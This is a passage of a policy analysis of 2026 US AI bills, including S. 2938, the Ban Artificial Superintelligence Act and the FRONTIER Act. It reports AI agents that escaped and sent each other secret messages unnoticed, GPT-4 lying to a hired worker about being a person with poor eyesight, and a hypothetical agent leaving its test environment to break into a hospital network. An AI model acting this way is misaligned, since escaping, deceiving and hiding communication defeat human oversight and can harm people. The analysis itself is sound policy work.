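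The definition of loss of control is very broad. It covers a system that resists being shut down, but also one that "behaves contrary to its instruction", which would include a chatbot that writes 300 words when a user asks for 200. Such a broad definition is workable because a bad result carries no penalty. If Congress turned the list into a standard that models had to meet, it would need to narrow the definition.

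Laboratory tests aren't enough for the labor clause. Testers can try to make a model attack a simulated power grid, but they would need data from employers to find out how many jobs it will eliminate. Another of Hawley's proposals would supply some of that data by requiring companies to disclose layoffs related to AI.

S. 2938 does not require a model to pass its tests before release. A developer that gave the department everything it asked for could release a model that had done badly on every test. The department would give the developer a formal report on the risks and recommend ways to contain them, but the bill does not require the developer to follow the recommendations.

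Within 360 days of enactment, the secretary would have to send Congress a detailed plan for permanent federal oversight and update it every year. The plan would have to summarize the test results and recommend standards, certification procedures and licensing requirements. It would also have to propose ways to monitor AI hardware continuously and assess whether the tested systems might threaten jobs, civil liberties or human survival. The program would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

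The program would also have to prepare options for dealing with "artificial superintelligence", including "potential nationalization". The bill defines the term as AI that can pursue broad objectives on its own for long periods, can "match or exceed human cognitive performance and capabilities across most domains or tasks", and could change itself in ways that escape human control. This definition is less demanding than the usual one because it includes AI that only matches human performance.

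Chemical Facility Security News' *Review* (2025) pointed out that the bill gives the department no formal power to regulate, but called the result "a de facto regulatory scheme" that would certainly grow into an active one. This could happen because the bill does not say what taking part involves or when an evaluation is finished, so an official who disliked a model could delay its release by repeatedly asking the company for more material.

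### Why Hawley and Blumenthal can share a bill

Hawley and Blumenthal disagree about abortion, guns and most other questions that divide their parties, but they have worked together on AI since they led the 2023 hearings. In July 2025 they introduced a bill against companies that train AI on pirated creative works.

Democrats who have always favored consumer protection and Republican populists can also share a complaint about technology companies' products without agreeing on what a good society looks like. In *Hawley, Blumenthal Introduce Bipartisan AI Evaluation Legislation to Put Americans First* (2025), from Josh Hawley's office, Hawley said that the risks of Big Tech's products "continue to grow unchecked and underreported", and Blumenthal said that companies had rushed unsafe products to market.

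The bill probably helped by postponing the hardest decision, which was whether to create a licensing agency, an idea Hawley resisted in 2023. Hawley can support the bill as a way to inform Congress, with an end date and no new agency, while Blumenthal can support it as a first step toward permanent oversight, since the department would have to recommend licensing requirements within a year. If those recommendations arrived, the two senators would have to decide whether they wanted the agency.

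In September 2026 they asked congressional leaders for a vote, writing that "Industry-led evaluations are not enough" (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*). The bill had not become law by early December.

### Bannon and Sanders at the Pro-Human Assembly

On September 15, 2026, the day Solender reported on the letter, Bannon and Bernie Sanders, the left-wing senator from Vermont, spoke one after the other at the Pro-Human Assembly, a conference in Washington. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of AI, organized it. In March the institute had published 33 principles, including that humans must stay in charge of AI and that companies should be accountable for it. Clergy, actors, and parents whose children had died by suicide after talking to chatbots also attended, according to NPR's *Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon to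 share a stage* (2026).

Sanders said that regulating AI was neither progressive nor conservative but "as American as apple pie". Bannon praised Sanders's summary of the risks and then attacked the same companies. *AI alarm brings Bernie, Bannon together at D.C. summit* (Curi, 2026) quotes him as saying, "The American citizens are not gonna be supplicants to the oligarchs anymore." He also accused AI executives of wanting to "socialize all the risk", including through future bailouts, while keeping the profits. Many conservatives said the same about banks after the 2008 financial crisis, so his audience on the right already knew the argument.

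Sanders wanted Trump to negotiate a treaty with Xi Jinping to pause advanced AI, while Bannon wanted to cut China off from American chips and technology before turning to rules at home. These plans are hard to combine because a treaty needs China's cooperation, which a technology blockade would make less likely.

They also disagreed about who should act. Sanders looked to Congress. Bannon preferred executive action by Trump because he expected legislation to be complicated and slow, according to *AI Fears pair Bernie with Bannon* (Shepard and Birnbaum, 2026). But Trump had called the existential fears "a hoax" the day before, and two weeks later the White House announced that several of the executives Bannon was complaining about had signed a voluntary accord. Even if Bannon had persuaded Trump, the next president could have revoked an executive order.

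The conference showed that people from opposite ends of American politics now dislike the same companies for similar reasons. The two men agreed much less on what legislation they would support.

### Distrust of the government

Some conservatives fear both the government and the AI companies. In Townhall's *Why Conservatives Must Lead on Securing AI*, Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the advocacy group Alliance for Secure AI, warns that "Big Tech and Big Government" could use advanced AI to track Americans and silence dissent. He recalls the 2013 NSA surveillance scandal and accuses technology companies of colluding with the Biden administration. He names Hawley, Bannon and Florida's governor, Ron DeSantis, who ran for president in 2024, among the conservatives who have joined the fight for AI safety, but he doesn't describe DeSantis's position.

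S. 2938 should worry readers who have these fears. It would give a federal department copies of the most powerful models and the data used to develop them, which could include users' conversations. The testing would be classified, which would keep dangerous findings from criminals but make it hard for the public to tell whether officials were too strict, too lenient or too friendly with a company.

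Hawley shares some of this distrust. He told Compact that rule by experts is often an oligarchy in practice and that regulators can never keep up with a complex society, but in the same interview he asked for national "guardrails". He reconciles these positions by favoring a few firm rules, such as a ban on companion chatbots for children, over an agency with wide discretion. This approach works well for children, because legislators can specify what a chatbot must not do to them, but less well for frontier models, whose dangers Congress can't list in advance. For those models, even Hawley asks a department of experts for advice.

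Senator Hawley's more pro-market critics think he has given up too much. Jessica Melugin responded to his June article, and Morning Answer Chicago summarized her argument in the headline *Senator Hawley’s AI Concerns Are Legitimate But His Government-First Conclusions Are Wrong*.

Thomas Massie, an outgoing Republican representative from Kentucky, doubts that Congress will act. In a reply to Dario Amodei on X, he said that technology executives write the laws meant to regulate them and set up political action committees to fund politicians. "I don’t think Congress will ever bite the hand that feeds it," he wrote, as quoted in Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus* (2026). He put his hopes in a future president and cabinet.

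Hawley had already accepted much of this diagnosis when he blamed industry pressure for delaying the GUARD Act. He argues that voters can outweigh donors, as they did in Festus. But the Festus council approved the data center before voters removed any of its members, and a senator can go up to six years without facing voters. The 22–0 vote doesn't settle the argument either, because members can safely support a bill in committee if they expect their leaders never to bring it to the floor.

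Massie's objection is more damaging to S. 2938 than to Hawley's liability bills. Under S. 2938, Congress would have to vote again to change the threshold, adopt permanent rules or extend the program beyond seven years, and the industry could lobby against each vote. Congress would have to defy its donors only once to create a right to sue. A family could then hire a lawyer and take its case to a jury without further help from Congress. Some families may be able to sue even without a new federal law, since Ohm told Hawley's hearing that existing state injury law could serve as a basis for holding AI companies to account.

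## A pause on advanced AI and a ban on superintelligence

Bernie Sanders, the Vermont independent who ran for president in 2016 and 2020, wants a law that would let officials stop a company from training a dangerous model, which neither Romney's bill nor Hawley's would do. He and Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, have proposed to ban superintelligence permanently and to pause work on the most advanced AI until a new federal department has written rules for it.

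Sanders and Casar argue that advanced AI could escape human control and that a few rich owners would take most of the wealth and power it creates. Their September 3, 2026, announcement, published by Sanders's office as *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, combines both concerns in a promise to stop "AI oligarchs from building machines humans cannot control".

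The arguments do not depend on each other. People would have to worry about what a superintelligence's owner did with it even if the company kept perfect control, while the owner's intentions would hardly matter if nobody could control it. Sanders's underlying complaint, that a handful of executives are making the decision for everyone else, applies in both cases. In *Sen. Sanders seeks Vermonters’ views on AI, robotics technology*, Sanders wrote that the billionaires who own the major AI companies must not "play God".

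### From jobs to human survival

Sanders focused first on jobs. In October 2025, his office published a report warning that AI could eliminate nearly 100 million American jobs, according to *Bernie Sanders declared AI a national emergency* (Gioino, 2026). That December, he asked whether Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and Jeff Bezos were "staying up nights worrying about working people", The Independent reported.

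On February 25, 2026, Bernie Sanders told the Senate that AI and robotics had begun "the most profound technological revolution in world history" (Congressional Record, 2026). At that point he spoke mostly about unemployment and inequality, but he also mentioned existential risks (Gairola, 2026, *Bernie Sanders Targets Elon Musk, Jeff Bezos, Mark Zuckerberg In Senate Speech*).

A month later, Sanders and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, a New York Democrat, proposed halting construction of new data centers until Congress passed a law to protect the public from AI. The Senate bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act*, opens with findings largely about work and wealth. The copy published by Sanders's office states that Jeff Bezos is worth $233 billion and that Amazon plans to replace at least 600,000 warehouse workers with robots. In the office's announcement, *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez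 Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), Ocasio-Cortez spoke more broadly of "the existential harm AI poses to our society".

In June, Sanders introduced a bill to create a public investment fund, financed by a one-time tax on the stock of the largest AI companies. The fund would pay each American $1,000 a year. The fund is in tension with a ban, because it would give every household a small stake in the success of the companies he wants to hold back.

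By September he was putting the risk of losing control of AI first. The announcement of the ban focused on OpenAI's escaped agents, which had sent each other tens of thousands of secret messages, including "We should obey collective". OpenAI took nearly two weeks to notice. The announcement also said that OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic had each once promised to stop or delay work if the technology advanced faster than safety measures.

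These incidents probably explain most of the change, since Sanders cites them so often. He is also thinking about the 2028 presidential election. *Progressive Democrats push superintelligence ban* (Wu, 2026) reports that progressives in Congress want lawmakers and potential Democratic candidates to make the ban a top priority. "Candidates have got to start talking about it now," Sanders said.

### What counts as superintelligence

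Sanders and Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on September 23, 2026. It would prohibit anyone from building or deploying superintelligence, which it defines as either a system that beats human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks (Stan, 2026, *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*) or one that could plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity.

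A model that met either criterion would be illegal, even if it was mediocre at law and poetry but could organize a worldwide epidemic. The Hawley–Blumenthal bill is narrower on this point because the U.S. Senate text requires a superintelligence to have all of the listed characteristics.

Sanders and Casar had first proposed a lower bar. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, their September 3 summary, covered systems that "match or exceed" human performance across "a broad range" of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. OpenAI released its Astra model the same day, and its president, Greg Brockman, said the model might be powerful enough to count as artificial general intelligence, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). That term usually means AI that equals people at most mental work. If Brockman was right, the summary's wording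 would have banned a model already on sale.

The bill also covers what it calls "superintelligence precursor characteristics". Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) lists the ability to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, and to modify the system's own functions. The article describes a ban on systems that display these traits, but Stan, citing the sponsors' section-by-section summary, describes self-modification as a warning sign for officials to watch for.

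Some existing models would fail the test for deception. In 2023, when testers had GPT-4 ask a hired worker to solve a puzzle meant to keep out robots, the model told the worker that it was a person with poor eyesight. A ban on any system that can deceive people would therefore cover much of the current market, while treating deception as a warning sign would only subject those systems to closer inspection.

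### The pause and the Department of Artificial Intelligence

The pause would begin as soon as the bill became law. It would cover development of systems trained with at least 10^25 computing operations, a tenth of the threshold in Biden's order and in the Romney and Hawley bills. By outside estimates, OpenAI used about twice the bill's threshold to train GPT-4, released in March 2023, so the pause would stop work on new models of that size as well as larger ones. Casar told reporters that the pause would not apply to all AI, and developers could keep training systems below the threshold.

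Work could resume once a new cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules. The bill gives no date for this. When Congress created the Department of Homeland Security in 2002, the department took over most of its agencies within about four months, but those agencies already had employees. An AI department would have to recruit many of its experts from the companies subject to the pause.

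A condition of this kind also gives the president a lot of influence over the length of the pause. A president could extend it for years by leaving posts empty, or end it early by quickly filling the department with people from the industry and approving weak rules. Supporters who distrust Trump would be giving that choice to him or a successor like him.

After the pause, any company that built or sold advanced AI would need a charter from the department. The company would have to submit a plan before it started developing a system and get final approval before releasing it to the public. The department would monitor frontier models at every stage, with advice from a board of independent experts. The department would also supervise the removal of dangerous abilities, such as evading a command to shut down, and the destruction of any superintelligence.

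These powers would fill the gap in the Romney and Hawley bills because officials would see a plan before training began and could step in at any point after that.

A court could dissolve a company that broke or tried to get around the ban or the pause, a punishment the sponsors call "the corporate death penalty". A person could go to prison for up to 20 years, twice the maximum in Romney's bill. Sanders and Casar compare this with the existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons.

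The bill would also make it American policy to prevent superintelligence everywhere. The new department would work with the State Department on international agreements, and the government would coordinate with allies and use export controls. Neither the start nor the end of the domestic pause would depend on these efforts succeeding.

### Declaring a national emergency

On December 2, 2026, Sanders told the Senate that AI was "a national emergency" that demanded "immediate and bold action from Congress". He listed dangers to jobs, privacy, democracy and children, but he most feared for human survival. "There is a real possibility that AI could escape human control," he said, according to *Bernie Sanders Declares National Emergency Over AI, Demands Ban* (Giella, 2026).

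Sanders said he was not an expert but listened to experts, and he quoted several. They included the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, along with Musk and Dario Amodei, who run two of the companies Sanders wants to restrain (Curi, 2026, *Bernie Sanders to declare AI a national emergency on Senate floor*). Sanders also pointed to local votes against data centers in the midterms.

The speech was weaker on the outages that had disrupted banks, air travel and email a few weeks earlier. Sanders suggested they might be the start of "catastrophic breakdowns" in the country's infrastructure. The Trump administration said they were not major coordinated cyberattacks. Lawmakers have asked for a review board to investigate, and until someone does, the outages are poor evidence for either side.

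Under the National Emergencies Act of 1976, only the president, not a senator, can declare a national emergency in the legal sense. He must publish the declaration and name the laws whose emergency powers he means to use. The declaration lapses after a year unless he renews it, and Congress can vote to end it sooner, though he can veto that. In 2015, for example, Barack Obama declared an emergency over foreign cyberattacks, which allowed the Treasury to freeze the American assets of hackers abroad.

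A president's declaration would only let the president use powers that Congress has already granted in other laws, which it wrote without superintelligence in mind. The declaration itself would not ban superintelligence. A president who used those powers to stop an American company from training a model would probably have to defend the order in court.

Congress could pass a law requiring the president to declare an emergency. In 2021, Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez and Earl Blumenauer of Oregon introduced a bill to do this for climate change, but it did not pass. In December 2026, Sanders instead asked Congress for the pause and the ban, which would last longer than an emergency because the next president could end an emergency.

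Sanders's declaration did not change any law, release any money or stop any training run. The bill had been in the Senate Commerce Committee without action since September, and no vote followed his speech. It will expire at the end of this Congress, and Sanders plans to reintroduce it in 2027.

A speech can still draw colleagues' and voters' attention to an issue. In December 2010 Sanders spoke for more than eight and a half hours against a tax deal. The Senate passed the deal anyway, but the speech made him a national figure. This time he is also due to lead the Senate committee on health, education and labor again, starting in January. He could call AI executives to testify before it about jobs, but another senator will chair the Commerce Committee and decide whether to take up his bill.

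### Could anyone enforce the ban?

In *Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a post on a personal technology blog, Ganglani (2026) argues that the definition is the bill's main weakness. A developer cannot be sure what a model will be able to do until it has trained the model, so its lawyers could not tell its engineers in advance what was legal. Too broad a definition would outlaw ordinary research, while one that was too narrow would apply only when it was too late.

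"Most domains or tasks" is particularly hard to apply because the result depends on how someone counts the tasks. A model that beats nearly everyone at mathematics and programming but cannot manage a kitchen could either meet the definition or fall short of it. "Modify its own functions" is similarly hard to apply. Ganglani points out that software that automatically searches for better training settings is already a weak form of self-improvement.

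Vagueness is a bigger problem in this bill than in Hawley's, which sets no penalty for a bad test result. American courts can strike down a criminal law if an ordinary person could not tell what it forbids, and a researcher facing 20 years in prison under this bill would ask a court to do so.

The bill's less-noticed rules on training compute and charters are its best protection against this objection. A company can calculate whether a training run will reach 10^25 operations, and it will know whether it has a charter, so prosecutors could enforce these rules without proving that anything was superintelligent. Officials would also have a chance to examine a model long before it came close to the banned category and tell its developer where they thought the line was.

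Developers keep finding ways to get more ability out of the same amount of computing, so a lab could stay just under the computing threshold and still build something dangerous. The department would have to lower the threshold over time or find a better measure, and each change would affect more developers.

### Foreign developers and lost benefits

A US ban would not bind laboratories in other countries, and many critics expect China to keep developing the technology. Casar acknowledged that some people, including some in the technology industry, oppose a mandatory domestic pause without an international agreement. Sanders answers that the United States and China will have to cooperate, as the United States and the Soviet Union did on nuclear weapons. He told the Associated Press that "Ronald Reagan, arch-conservative, was smart enough" to negotiate with Mikhail Gorbachev (Cappelletti, 2026,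 *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*).

The example of Reagan and Gorbachev supports a treaty better than it supports Sanders's bill. In 1987 they agreed to destroy the same classes of missiles and to let each side inspect the other, and Reagan did not scrap his own missiles first. Sanders's pause would start before any talks had succeeded, although he could reply that a country asking others to stop is more believable if it has stopped.

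In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose halting dangerous AI advances in every participating country while letting people keep the safe AI applications they already have. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that has long warned about superintelligence.

A pause would also have a downside even if every country joined it. Daniel Castro, who heads the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank in Washington, called banning advances in AI "a profound mistake" in a statement on the day of the announcement (ITIF, 2026). He said more capable systems could speed up medical research and lower costs for families.

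Casar replied in effect that the country could have both. He said he was excited about the "medical breakthroughs" that AI might bring and stressed that the pause was limited. That is a fair answer for research that smaller models can do, but it does not help a patient whose treatment depends on a more capable model that nobody is allowed to build. How much patients would lose depends mostly on how long the pause lasts, which the bill does not settle.

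Zuckerberg has a different answer to Sanders's worry about oligarchs. In an essay that Gizmodo quotes, he wrote that the safest course with superintelligence is to "distribute it widely and give every person the ability to direct it." If that worked, no small group could keep the power for itself. But the plan assumes that people can direct a superintelligence, which Sanders doubts, and it would also give the technology to anyone who wanted to make a weapon.

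### Is Sanders an alarmist?

Sanders raised this objection himself in the December speech. He said that some people would call him "an alarmist and anti-innovation, anti-progress" and that the experts' fears might be misplaced, but that he "would rather be safe than sorry".

That is a reasonable rule when caution has few downsides or the danger is large enough to justify them. Castro thinks the downsides would be large. Sanders did not quantify the danger. His argument rests mostly on who is worried, but executives who say their product could end the world may be exaggerating its power.

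Employees who ask Congress to stop their own work are harder to dismiss, because they know the technology and have something to lose by speaking. Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, endorsed the bill and said of superintelligence that "we shouldn't be playing such games", as Cappelletti reported. Swante Scholz, who writes software at Google DeepMind but was speaking for himself, also supported the bill and thought an existential catastrophe was the most likely outcome on the current path. Both chose to speak, so we can't infer from their statements what most of their colleagues think.

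Sanders also compared AI companies with a toy maker whose product injures children and a restaurant that makes its customers sick. Governments respond to such cases by recalling particular toys and inspecting restaurants, without banning toys or restaurants in general. The comparison is a good argument for the charters and testing in his bill, but a much weaker one for a permanent ban, which also depends on the claim that nobody could ever make superintelligence safe.

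### Allies, Yang and Warren

Support for a pause is growing among Democrats. Abdul El-Sayed, who won a Senate seat in Michigan in November, has backed proposals similar to Sanders's. He will serve alongside Elissa Slotkin, who has reached much the same view of advanced models for national security reasons. Ro Khanna, the California Democrat who represents Silicon Valley, appeared there with Sanders in February and warned of a "new gilded age", according to *‘Slow this thing down’*. In September he called for an agreement with China on "basic inspections and safety standards", a more modest step than a ban.

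Andrew Yang, who ran against Sanders for the Democratic nomination in 2020, supported a pause more than three years before the bill. In March 2023 he signed an open letter from the Future of Life Institute that asked laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. It also asked governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories refused, but it did not ask for a permanent ban. Yang had built his campaign on the fear that automation would destroy jobs, and had proposed paying every adult $1,000 a month, twelve times what Sanders's fund would pay.

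Elizabeth Warren, a Massachusetts Democrat who also ran for president in 2020, shares Sanders's distrust of large technology companies but has acted on it differently. In July 2023 she and Lindsey Graham, a South Carolina Republican, proposed a commission that would license the biggest online platforms and could revoke a license for repeated wrongdoing. In December 2024 she and Eric Schmitt, a Missouri Republican, introduced a bill to keep a few companies from dominating the Pentagon's purchases of AI and cloud computing. Both proposals deal with the power of the companies' owners, and neither would have stopped a company from building superintelligence.

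Some AI safety advocates also hesitate to support the ban. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI credited Sanders and Casar for taking superintelligence seriously, but he did not endorse their ban and asked for "a more measured approach".

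## Bipartisan bills that pair safety rules with innovation

George Whitesides, a California Democrat, thinks Washington too often presents AI policy as a choice between doing nothing and banning the technology. "That's a false choice," he said, according to Newsweek. In early December 2026 he was setting up the House AI Safety and Innovation Caucus with Don Beyer, a Virginia Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican. It would be the first caucus in Congress to focus on the safety and security risks of advanced AI. A caucus is an informal group that cannot approve bills, but it can teach members about AI and help sponsors find votes.

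Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan wrote the FRONTIER Act, the most detailed bill of this kind. They want to put heavy duties on a few very large AI companies and leave almost everyone else alone. Their bill would let the government stop work on a dangerous model, as Sanders's would, but only in an emergency and for a limited time.

### Why an industry might want safety rules

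In a June 4, 2026, op-ed for Bloomberg Government, *America Needs One National Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, Obernolte and Trahan argued that one national standard would protect people in every state and give businesses "the clarity they need to invest". They also thought that a law written by both parties would outlast changes of Congress and president. Companies planning data centers several years ahead have good reason to want a law that lasts.

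Aviation offers some support for their view. In the 1920s, American aviation leaders asked Congress for federal safety rules because they thought the airplane could not succeed commercially without them. The Air Commerce Act of 1926 had the Commerce Department license pilots and certify aircraft. Air travel grew quickly afterward, though better planes and government airmail contracts also helped.

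AI companies may have less to gain from such rules. Airline passengers care about safety because a crash could kill them. A bank that buys an AI model will want to know whether it leaks customers' data, but has little commercial reason to ask whether a stranger could use the same model to design a virus. Rules against catastrophes would help the industry mainly by preventing a disaster that would lead voters to demand much harsher rules.

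Whitesides's phrase "false choice" is also a little unfair to the other side, since even Sanders and Casar would not ban AI altogether. A real choice remains when a model is both very useful and very dangerous, because someone has to decide whether to release it.

In July 2023, Vice President Kamala Harris, who became the Democratic presidential nominee in 2024, also said that advancing innovation or protecting consumers was a false choice. In London that November, she asked for legislation that would strengthen AI safety without stifling innovation. IAPP's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* (2026) reported that Amy Klobuchar, who ran for the Democratic nomination in 2020, has asked for "commonsense guardrails". Harris was defending the Biden administration's general approach, while Klobuchar was describing a bill she was negotiating with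 two Republicans.

### Who the FRONTIER Act covers

Obernolte introduced the bill, H.R. 9925, on July 23, 2026. It had five original cosponsors, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). The six sponsors are evenly split between the two parties. The House sent the bill to two committees, and LegiScan's *US HB9925* lists it as pending in Energy and Commerce. It had not become law by early December.

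The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) sorts companies into three tiers. Any company that has trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations, or has started to, is a *frontier developer*. It becomes a *large* frontier developer if, over the previous three years, it took in more than $50 million and spent at least $1 billion developing AI. A *very large* one took in more than $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion. Each tier has its own duties plus those of the tiers below it.

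A company has to meet both the revenue and the spending test, so a laboratory that spent $20 billion on research and sold nothing would stay in the lowest tier, even if it was building the world's most capable model. It would have to report accidents but would not need a safety plan or an outside examiner.

The bill covers *catastrophic risk*, which it defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must contribute by giving someone help beyond what is publicly available in making a biological, chemical, nuclear, radiological or cyber weapon, by carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime such as murder or theft with no meaningful human oversight, or by evading the control of its developer or user.

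This definition covers loss of control more fully than Romney's bill did. But it excludes job losses, and it would probably also exclude a chatbot that harmed thousands of teenagers in separate conversations, because no single incident would be large enough.

### Safety plans and outside examiners

Every frontier developer would have to publish a report on each new model by the day of its release. The report would describe what the model is for, how the company assessed the model's catastrophic risks and what it found. The company could black out trade secrets and security details, but would have to explain why and send the government a complete copy.

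A large developer would also have to publish a safety plan and follow it. The plan would state what level of risk the company considers unacceptable, how it tests for that risk, how it protects model weights from theft, and how it decides whether to release a model or use it in-house. An outside auditor would check each year whether the company had followed the plan. The company would also send the Commerce Department a summary every three months of the catastrophic risks from its internal use of its models.

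A company could pass this kind of audit by following a bad plan. The bill would therefore require very large developers to hire an *independent verification organization*, a private examiner with a federal license, to judge whether the plan and the company's safety work are good enough. The examiner would report at least every six months and could inspect records, staff and systems, including unreleased models.

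A company's precautions are good enough if they ensure that a model's expected benefits "outweigh its level of catastrophic risk", taking into account how likely and how large each is. The sponsors use this test to balance safety and innovation. It is sensible for an ordinary product, but it sets no upper limit on risk, so an examiner who expected a model to cure several cancers could approve it despite a small chance that it would kill a million people. Two careful examiners could also disagree widely, because nobody has good figures for the benefits or the risks.

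The company would choose its examiner and presumably pay it. Before the 2008 financial crisis, rating agencies gave high grades to bad mortgage securities whose issuers were paying for the ratings. The sponsors try to prevent this with conflict-of-interest rules and the threat of revoking an examiner's license. But they also protect examiners from nearly all lawsuits over a catastrophe. A victim could sue only for death or serious injury, and would have to prove willful misconduct by clear and convincing evidence.

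The examiner can recommend corrections, and the company must explain in writing what it will do about them. The bill lists fines for failing to answer and for lying, but not for an honest answer that is inadequate.

### A reportable incident, step by step

Suppose a company has taken in $9 billion over three years and spent $15 billion developing AI, which puts it in the top tier. One of its engineers discovers that an agent left its test environment and used a stolen password to enter a hospital's network. Under the bill as Obernolte introduced it in July, this is a *critical safety incident* because the company has lost control of a frontier model. The term also covers stolen model weights, a catastrophe, and a model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring in a way that substantially raises catastrophic risk.

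The company has 72 hours, until Thursday at 9 a.m., to send a confidential report to a new under secretary of commerce for AI security. It has to give the date, explain why the event qualifies and state whether the model was in internal use. If the agent has interfered with equipment that keeps patients alive, the company also has to tell a law enforcement agency within 24 hours, by Tuesday morning. State attorneys general can also see such reports if they have signed up for them.

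The company's examiner then has to reconsider its last assessment. If it decides that a favorable finding no longer holds, it has seven days to tell the under secretary and the company. The company then has seven days to describe its remedy, and the examiner has seven more to judge whether the remedy is adequate. The under secretary receives both documents and can order an extra assessment at any time.

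If the examiner concludes that the agent poses an *imminent* catastrophic risk, it must refer the matter to the commerce secretary within 72 hours. The secretary can then order the company to stop developing, releasing or using the model. The company normally gets a chance to fix the problem first, unless the danger is too urgent. The initial order is provisional and lasts up to 45 days. The company can request a hearing within the first 10 days, and the secretary must decide within 30 days of the request. A final order lasts 90 days, and the secretary can renew it with new findings. The company can challenge a final order in federal court in Washington, but the order stays in force unless the court suspends it.

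Reporting the break-in five days late could lead to a fine of up to $5 million, which is less than 15 hours of this company's revenue at its three-year average. Ignoring an emergency order could lead to a fine of up to $10 million a day, and anyone who did so willfully could go to prison for up to 10 years.

The 72-hour reporting period starts only when the company knows enough to believe that an incident has happened. OpenAI took nearly two weeks to notice its agents' activities in July, so an equally slow company could meet the deadline and still report about two weeks after the incident. The examiner offers some protection, because it also assesses how well a company monitors its models.

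The public might not hear about the hospital for a long time. The government would publish a final order, but the incident report would be confidential, and the under secretary's yearly summaries, which begin in 2028, would not name companies. Trahan's bill would make safety plans and redacted versions of examiners' regular reports public, but it would disclose much less about accidents, although she has praised it for putting AI safety where the public can see it.

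Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat and cosponsor, saw another gap after the Hugging Face break-in and wanted new language on containing models, Kelley (2026) reported in August in *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*. The July text requires a plan to explain how the company stops thieves from getting the weights, but has no specific requirement to explain how the company keeps an agent inside a test environment.

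### Limits on the government

The sponsors attached a condition that companies should like to the emergency power, which advocates of strict rules may welcome. The bill would make this procedure the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. A company could ask a court to block an order that did not follow it.

The Trump administration's reported restrictions on Anthropic's models in June followed no such published procedure. Under the FRONTIER Act, officials acting on these grounds would have to state their reasons in writing, notify Congress and let the order expire if they could not justify renewing it. The protection is incomplete because officials could still act for other reasons. But the bill would give developers a protection they now lack, making it the best evidence that safety rules can also serve companies.

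### The other proposals

The FRONTIER Act grew out of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, a discussion draft that Obernolte and Trahan released on June 4. In April, Obernolte had introduced a broad package, the American Leadership in AI Act, with Ted Lieu, a California Democrat. PYMNTS's *Bipartisan Pair of Lawmakers Introduce Omnibus AI Bill* (2026) described it as combining proposals from both parties.

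The June draft ran to 269 pages. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) lists separate titles on frontier AI, the workforce, cybersecurity, and research and international cooperation. The draft would also block state laws about AI development for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The House Democratic Commission on AI opposed the draft within hours. Industry, civil society and labor groups also opposed it, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*.

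Seven weeks later the sponsors introduced the FRONTIER Act, which kept mainly the draft's frontier provisions. Scott Peters, a California Democrat who supported both versions, said he had backed the draft "so we could develop a better bill". The shorter bill gives fewer groups a reason to object, but it offers little to workers worried about automation. It dropped the draft's efforts to measure AI's effects on jobs, including a requirement that companies disclose more about mass layoffs in which AI was a substantial factor.

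The FRONTIER Act also dropped the draft's funding for a government tester and relies on private examiners. The draft would have provided $300 million for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's office for evaluating frontier models, according to Gizmodo's *New Bipartisan Legislation Takes a Big Step Forward in Restricting State Regulation*. A separate Obernolte bill would establish CAISI in law, and the House Science Committee approved that bill on June 25, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026).

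Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced their AI Kill Switch Act on the same day as the FRONTIER Act. The Kill Switch Act would let the Department of Homeland Security shut down AI systems it considered capable of "catastrophic harm", according to Law360's *Proposed AI Bill Lets DHS Hit 'Kill Switch' On Risky Systems*. Baeza Garcia (2026) reported in *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack* that the government could also restrict a model without shutting it down. In September, Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday* that Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, was planning a Senate bill with a similar aim.

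A kill switch is easy to explain to voters, but an official can use it only after learning that a model is dangerous. The FRONTIER Act's reports and examiners would provide that information. But the two bills conflict as written. The FRONTIER Act would override any other power to stop a model over an imminent catastrophic risk, unless the law granting that power expressly referred to the FRONTIER Act. If Congress passed both bills without fixing this, Homeland Security might be unable to use its kill switch in the kind of emergency it was meant for.

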